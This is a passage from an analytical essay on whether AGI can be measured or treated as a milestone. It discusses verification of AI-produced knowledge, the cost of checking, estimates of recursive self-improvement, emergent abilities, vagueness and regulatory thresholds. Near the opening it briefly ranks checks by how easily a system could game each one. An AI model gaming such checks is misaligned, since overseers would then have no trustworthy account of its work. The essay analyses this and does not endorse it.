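Most research by language-model agents relies on the lower tiers. The ranking is debatable, especially where it places tests and citations above human experts. Engineers found many of the faults in SWE-bench's tests, and a genuine citation may support a false conclusion. The ranking is more convincing as a guide to how easily a system could game each check than as a guide to how often the check is right.

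A single piece of work can also involve several tiers. When an AI system translates a conjecture into Lean and proves it, the proof belongs in tier I, but a model's opinion may be the only evidence that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one part can lend undeserved credibility to the rest. In medicine, an agent may predict the outcome of a trial that nobody has run. A reviewer can confirm that the studies the agent cites exist, but not that the prediction is correct.

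They also examined what the developers of 24 research systems had disclosed. Code was available for 83 per cent of the systems, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38 per cent. Developers also reported checking whether results were new for only 38 per cent of the systems. The sample is small and covers mainly computational research, and the reviewers agreed less often about novelty checks than about which files were available. Still, outsiders would struggle to audit a store of knowledge that relied on most of these systems.

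These differences distort any total of verified results. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 true results a year in each of two fields, mathematics and medicine, but checkers can confirm 900 of the theorems and only 20 of the medical claims. Its verified results would accumulate 45 times as fast in mathematics. People could easily conclude that the system is better at mathematics, when the difference comes from how many results checkers can confirm in each field.

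### The cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect a widening gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge increase. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long people must wait to see what happens.

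Suppose that people can check everything a system produces today, but its output doubles every year while their capacity to check it grows by 10 per cent. After five years, output would have grown 32-fold, and people could check only about 5 per cent of it. If only checked claims entered the store, its yearly intake would have grown by about 60 per cent, so the measure would mostly track the number of checkers.

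AI systems could do the checking instead, but Catalini and colleagues argue that this creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots. They also expect the supply of human experts to shrink, because automation removes the junior work through which people learn to judge results. Their model is theoretical, and the size of the gap will vary between fields. In formal mathematics, checking takes very little effort, and much of the human work is reading what the system has proved. Slides on the Topos Institute's website (2026) list turning formal results back into ordinary mathematics as one of four challenges for large-scale translation.

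Catalini and colleagues sympathise with the gradualist in calling the exact threshold of human parity "economically and philosophically moot", since human and machine intelligence have different strengths. But their own argument implies that the size of a body of verified results is a poor substitute for that threshold.

### Knowledge and intelligence

A library can double in size without becoming more intelligent. Mathlib contains around two million lines of Lean, according to Math, Inc.'s *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization*, but it has never solved a problem by itself. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) makes a similar point about a pocket calculator, whose circuits contain knowledge of arithmetic although it never learns. Intelligence doesn't require a large store of knowledge either. Thomas points out that prehistoric humans certainly had general intelligence,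 and they had written down no theorems.

The gradualist can answer that the intelligence belongs to the system that builds the store, and that the store's growth measures that intelligence. But very simple systems can make a store grow. A short program could print "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 2 = 3" and so on, adding millions of statements that Lean would accept. Szegedy noted that renaming the variables in old true statements also produces new ones in bulk.

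Counting lines of code instead of claims doesn't help. While formalising work on sphere packing, Math, Inc. used Gauss to tidy up its own code, cutting it from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000 (*Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing*, 2026). The shorter version was better, but counted by lines, it would be a loss of more than half.

A better measure would give important results more weight, but it is hard to say how much. If weight depended on how often later proofs used a result, the rule that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* would outrank Fermat's Last Theorem. If it depended on the length of the proof, finding a shorter proof would reduce the score. Experts could rate each result, but they would disagree, and their ratings would change. Szegedy observed that what seemed interesting a century ago may look trivial today, and that nobody knew how to guide a search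 automatically towards interesting theorems.

Even if the store were perfectly weighted, we still wouldn't know whether the ability lay in the system or in its notes. Replacing the language model partway through a long project, as Zappa suggests, could help answer this. If the new model performed as well with the same store as the old one had, much of the acquired expertise would be in the store. If performance collapsed, much of it had probably been in the old model.

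### Popper, Deutsch and explanation

The philosopher Karl Popper would have objected to the word "verified". No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, though a single black one refutes the claim. He concluded that scientists never prove a general theory. They propose bold conjectures, try to refute them, and keep each one until it is refuted. In 1850, a careful verifier would have accepted Newton's theory of gravity, which had just led astronomers to the planet Neptune, yet general relativity replaced it in the next century.

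A store could allow for this by marking each theory as "not yet refuted" or by giving it a probability. Many philosophers would prefer a probability because they think, against Popper, that evidence can make a theory more probable. Theorems are less vulnerable, since no observation can overturn a valid proof from stated axioms.

The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, raises a deeper difficulty for the proposal. He holds that the most important knowledge consists of explanations, and that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves whenever her daughter Persephone returns to the underworld. A storyteller could replace the grief with anger and explain winter just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary, because the tilt also explains why Australia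 has summer in December.

A table of sunrise times for 1,000 towns over a year contains 365,000 claims that anyone with a clock can check. The Earth's rotation, tilt and orbit explain all of them, along with the sunrise times in every town the table omits. Someone who counted claims would rank the table far above the explanation. A system that discovered the explanation and deleted the table would have advanced knowledge, even though it would then hold far fewer claims. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their model treats discoveries as separate items and does not capture changes in how scientists conceive of a problem.

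Thomas uses these ideas to define AGI as a non-biological system "capable of the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". He defines explanatory knowledge as knowledge that people or machines produce by conjecture, criticism and error correction. It must describe unseen mechanisms and support conclusions about what would happen if something were changed. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system creates such knowledge, and competence as the ability to use it. A model that had absorbed every medical textbook could therefore be a highly competent doctor with little intelligence.

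By this definition, a growing store of verified knowledge can't show that AGI has arrived. Any record is finite, and a system that has created a thousand good explanations might be unable to create another. Thomas accepts that no test could be conclusive, and recommends a range of tests based on a theory of how the particular system works.

He also argues that language models fall short, because training only selects among the functions that a fixed architecture can represent, and engineers have to enlarge that range. But people invent new concepts without redesigning their brains, so a fixed architecture need not rule out new explanations. An agent that can write programs and keep notes may be able to express ideas that its designers never considered. We need experiments to find out whether current agents do this well.

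### What the growth of a store can track

Testers could fix a system's version, computing budget and human help, record its results separately by field and type of check, and subtract every claim later withdrawn. Growth in the store of verified knowledge would then be good evidence of how much reliable work that system can do in fields where checking takes little effort. Testers could learn more by giving it a field it had never worked in and measuring how quickly it became productive there, which is close to the demonstration Szegedy had in mind.

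Zappa proposes to replace the word "general" with a ladder of this kind. A system at the lowest level can check, connect, derive and use claims within one field, and can recognise questions outside what it knows. Higher levels require the same design to work in a second and third field, and then to answer questions by combining knowledge from independent stores. At the top level, the system extends its own coverage without people supplying the means. Zappa thinks this level may be unreachable, and he does not claim that his design would lead to AGI. Each level has a test, so somebody still has to decide what counts as passing.

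No version of the store would record abilities that don't produce checkable claims, such as comforting a frightened child or noticing that a colleague is about to resign. The total number of results also can't settle a yes-or-no question. If a law imposed extra safeguards on AGI, a regulator who knew that a system had produced 90,000 verified results would still not know whether the law applied to it. Legislators could set a threshold number of results, which would need justification like any other threshold, or they could rewrite the law to refer to particular abilities instead of AGI.

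## Is there a point at which a system becomes generally intelligent?

Applying a law that refers to AGI requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a system qualifies, and accumulating test results can't provide one. Whether a definite answer exists depends on whether general intelligence appears abruptly and whether the word "AGI" has a sharp boundary. Whether institutions should set a threshold anyway is a separate question.

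### The comparison with Turing-completeness

Some boundaries in computing are sharp. A programming language either is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation a computer could carry out, or is not. If every loop in a language runs a number of times fixed before it starts, every program in it eventually stops, and there are functions it can never compute, however much time and memory it has. Adding one instruction, a loop that repeats until some condition holds, makes the language Turing-complete.

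Some people expect an abrupt transition to general intelligence because they think it depends on being able to invent a method for whatever problem comes up. In their view, a system that can do this can build up any other ability it needs, while a system with a fixed stock of methods, however large, can solve only the problems those methods fit. Two systems might therefore have nearly the same pass rate on familiar tasks even though only one of them is generally intelligent.

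But a Turing-complete system can be too slow to be useful. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, is Turing-complete but impractical for everyday computing. A system might likewise become generally intelligent while still too slow and unreliable for anyone to notice. People develop most new methods through long trial and error and by copying each other. An early language model that wrote down ideas, tried them and kept the good ones might have done the same, though at enormous expense. In that case the boundary is real, but AI systems crossed it years ago without the consequences people expect from AGI.

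According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas puts a boundary of roughly this kind at language. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task because a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but Agüera y Arcas thinks language models differ because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separate. Even if he is right, the boundary need not be near human performance, which Ben Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

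The comparison is also hard to test, because nobody has identified what corresponds to the missing instruction. One possible test would be to teach a system an unfamiliar board game about as complex as chess and compare it with human beginners. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests it might do well. If a system passed such a test and then kept improving at the usual pace, it would be much harder to believe that general intelligence brings an explosion of ability.

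### Self-improvement that sustains itself

An abrupt change could also come from feedback, since AI systems now help with the research that produces their successors. Suppose that a gain of one unit in a model's ability speeds up research enough to give its successor another 0.6 units, which leads to another 0.36, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and total 2.5 units. If each gain instead led to a gain 1.2 times as large, the gains would keep growing until something else limited them. There is a sharp boundary between these two cases, where the ratio of each gain to the previous one is exactly 1.

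Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate which side of it AI research is on. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

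**return to research × growth in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1**

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because they estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is the number of index points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The condition therefore holds if each index point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

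Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 index points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If the whole increase came from those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent to productivity, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. Reaching 15 per cent per point would require Claude to make staff more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, although they think it is getting stronger.

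This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and this may well be happening, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

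An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If training a model involves two steps that each take half the computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total only falls by about half. Further progress then depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may speed up work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, well before messier work. The resulting system would have more uneven abilities and would not necessarily be more general.

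Even a lasting acceleration would not have to begin when a system became AGI. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a ratio much like the one above:

**R = χ·a / σ**

Here *a* is how much a gain in ability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing and development, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Gains grow from one generation to the next if *R* is above 1. The formula contains no particular level of ability, and in his simulations Burtsev simply assigns AGI the value 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

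The tipping point may not belong to any single system either. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work and gain 0.4 from each other's published results and tools. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, with a ratio of 1.1. Burtsev's model is theoretical, and he does not estimate its values from data. Still, it shows that crossing this boundary would change how fast abilities grow, even though the systems in use the day before and the day after could be equally general.

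### Apparent jumps in language models

Much of the evidence for abrupt changes in ability comes from comparing small language models with large ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

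In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the chance of success is the fifth power of the chance for one digit, by the same arithmetic that makes long chains of steps fail. Steady improvement on single digits then looks like a sudden leap:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
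|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only completely correct answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many changes each needed to become correct, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model performed above chance. Earlier tests had been too small to distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

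Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in it appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the team applied the Brier score to the probabilities the models gave the options. The team also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

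Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They had found that small models were improving on six of the tasks even while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered the metric "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require getting a long string of digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues answered with the LaMDA result, which came from multiple-choice tasks.

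Later work has argued that some of the jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two large multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only once the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in the share of correct answers, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, so a crude metric cannot have created it. However, improvement after that point may still be gradual. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, though small models may not be a good guide to large ones.

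Averages can also hide jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that models trained from different random starting points may split into those that have an ability and those that lack it, with few in between. If the share that have it grows with model size, average performance rises gradually.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews another explanation, that many apparently new abilities are only the effect of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If so, there would be fewer separate jumps. But in-context learning is useful for many kinds of task, so if it appeared abruptly, it would be the closest thing in this literature to a jump in generality.

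Some abilities therefore probably do change abruptly, but this is weak evidence that general intelligence does. The abilities that Wei and colleagues list appeared at very different scales. PaLM needed about 100 times as much training computation for the word-meaning test as GPT-3 needed for three-digit sums. Hundreds of small jumps at different scales add up to a roughly steady rise. According to Cunningham and colleagues, each time training computation is multiplied by the same factor, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by almost the same amount, and this has held over many orders of magnitude. This does not rule out a future jump, but the record so far shows no sign of one.

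A criterion for AGI can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump, an effect that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes for pass marks in general. If three successive models pass 94.0, 94.6 and 95.2 per cent of the tasks and the criterion is 95 per cent, only the third counts as AGI, although the score rose by 0.6 percentage points each time.

### The sorites paradox

A million grains of sand make a heap. If you take one grain away from a heap, you still have a heap. But if you do this 999,999 times, you have to conclude that a single grain is a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and traditionally attributed to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived in the fourth century BC.

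The same argument works for pass rates. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the difference between 95.1 and 94.9 per cent is two tasks, which seem too few to separate a generally intelligent system from one that is not. But if a system that passes all 1,000 is AGI, and failing one more task never changes that, then a system that passes none is also AGI.

Measurement error is part of what makes it hard to tell 94.9 from 95.1 per cent. If these are the true success rates of two systems, the weaker one has about a 40 per cent chance of scoring higher on a fresh set of 1,000 tasks. Testing on more tasks would solve this problem, but the paradox would remain even if everyone knew both rates exactly.

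Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Timothy Williamson holds that one grain makes the difference, but nobody can know which. Others think truth comes in degrees, so each step is very nearly true and the small losses of truth add up. Kit Fine proposed that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a sentence is true only if it is true under all of them.

Fine's approach is easy to apply to AGI. Suppose, for simplicity, that pass rates are the right measure and that any threshold from 90 to 99 per cent is acceptable. A system that passes 30 per cent of the tasks is not AGI under any of these thresholds, and one that passes 99.9 per cent is AGI under all of them. The systems at 94.9 and 95.1 per cent are both borderline, because each meets some of the thresholds but not others. A rule that puts the line between them can be useful, but it doesn't show that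 they differ in kind.

None of these philosophers thinks that a single grain is a heap, and a concept with a vague boundary can still have clear cases. Nobody knows the exact second night begins, but midnight is certainly night. Deep Blue was clearly not AGI, and a system that could match any adult at any mental task clearly would be. The lack of a sharp boundary therefore doesn't show that no system could ever qualify as AGI, or that every claim about AGI is meaningless.

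Vagueness also differs from disagreement about definitions. Agüera y Arcas counts early language models as general, while Bach requires far more efficient learning, so they are using different standards. They could settle this by agreeing on one standard, but it would probably still have borderline cases. How much those cases matter depends on how quickly systems improve. If one generation passed 40 per cent of the tasks and the next passed 99.9 per cent, no system would be borderline. Gradual improvement is likely to produce several borderline systems.

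### Lines that people draw for convenience

The age of majority, like the voting age, does not mark a natural break. Parliament lowered it in England from 21 to 18 with effect from 1970, and nobody thought that young people had suddenly become more mature. A shopkeeper can still use it to tell which customers can make a binding contract.

An age threshold works partly because a birth certificate usually settles whether someone has reached it, and because nobody can reach it early. Age also tracks maturity well enough on average. A criterion for AGI based on a pass rate is worse in all these respects. The tests are expensive, developers can train for them, and it is uncertain how well the result tracks general intelligence. A company that wanted to avoid regulation might also aim for a score just below the required rate.

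Institutions can choose thresholds that are easier to check. After OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from the published terms of their agreement, they relied on calendar dates. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can count operations, though the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

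The law also sets different age limits for different purposes. People in Britain can drive a car at 17, and Americans must be at least 35 to become president, but neither age defines adulthood. Similarly, a government could set one threshold for reporting a model to regulators, a higher one for outside testing and another for restricting its release, each based on the relevant ability. A developer would then gain less by staying just below any one threshold, and regulators would not have to decide which one meant AGI.

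### The case for dropping the milestone

If no natural break exists and better thresholds are available, AGI may not need to be a milestone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works and its use had immediate consequences. They expect AGI to have neither property. Companies took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as slowly, even if a laboratory announces that it has reached AGI.

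Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on economic impact depend as much on what people allow AI to do as on the system itself. Those based on a system's inner workings are hard to check, and those based on benchmarks encourage developers to aim at the benchmarks. They conclude that people could meaningfully recognise AGI only in retrospect, so a declaration gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

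The declarations of September 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, since they were disputed at once and triggered nothing in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. But even when economic change is slow, a government may have to respond to a particular ability long before most businesses have found a use for it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the Trump administration, which had largely left AI companies alone, reacted to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This is more an objection to complacency about new models than to dropping AGI, because the government did not first have to decide whether Mythos was AGI.

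Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for self-improvement. They doubt that it will bring unlimited speed-ups, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. They add that AGI might exist without self-improvement, or self-improvement without AGI, which agrees with Burtsev's model.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) focus more on how the term affects research. People who share a word easily assume that they share a goal, which hides disagreements about what AI should be for. A vague goal also leads to poor experiments, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it. They also warn that developers who promise a system will be able to do anything can put off deciding what it should do and how to test it. They call this "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts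 in software that programmers have to repair later.

They want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs a single unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is a worthy aim, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, and it would be even harder to tell when anyone had achieved the goal of benefiting them.

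### The case for a shared target

The best argument for keeping AGI as a milestone is that a shared target helps people forecast and prepare, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep global warming well below 2 degrees Celsius. The climate doesn't change abruptly at exactly 2 degrees, but the figure lets scientists compare emission plans and gives governments a common target to negotiate over. An AGI milestone could be useful in the same way. Preparing for mass unemployment or very capable autonomous systems takes years, and a government that waited for everyone to agree on a definition would probably start too late. Surveys that ask the same question every few years can also show whether experts expect powerful AI sooner than they used to.

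The climate target works because people can measure temperature and mostly agree on how, whereas "AGI" by itself has no such measure. One official may plan for a system that can do most office work, and another for a system that outperforms every scientist. Both may say they are preparing for AGI, but they need different plans. The argument therefore supports shared targets only if they are defined precisely enough for people to know that they share them.

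Researchers who study AI self-improvement have already replaced an ambiguous term with a more specific one. METR notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous progress. Cunningham and colleagues therefore stopped using it as a technical term and defined "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. They also listed the data that companies would have to publish for outsiders to measure it. People can forecast specific developments like this without agreeing on what AGI means. A 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues asked how likely it was that growth in effective computing, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters.
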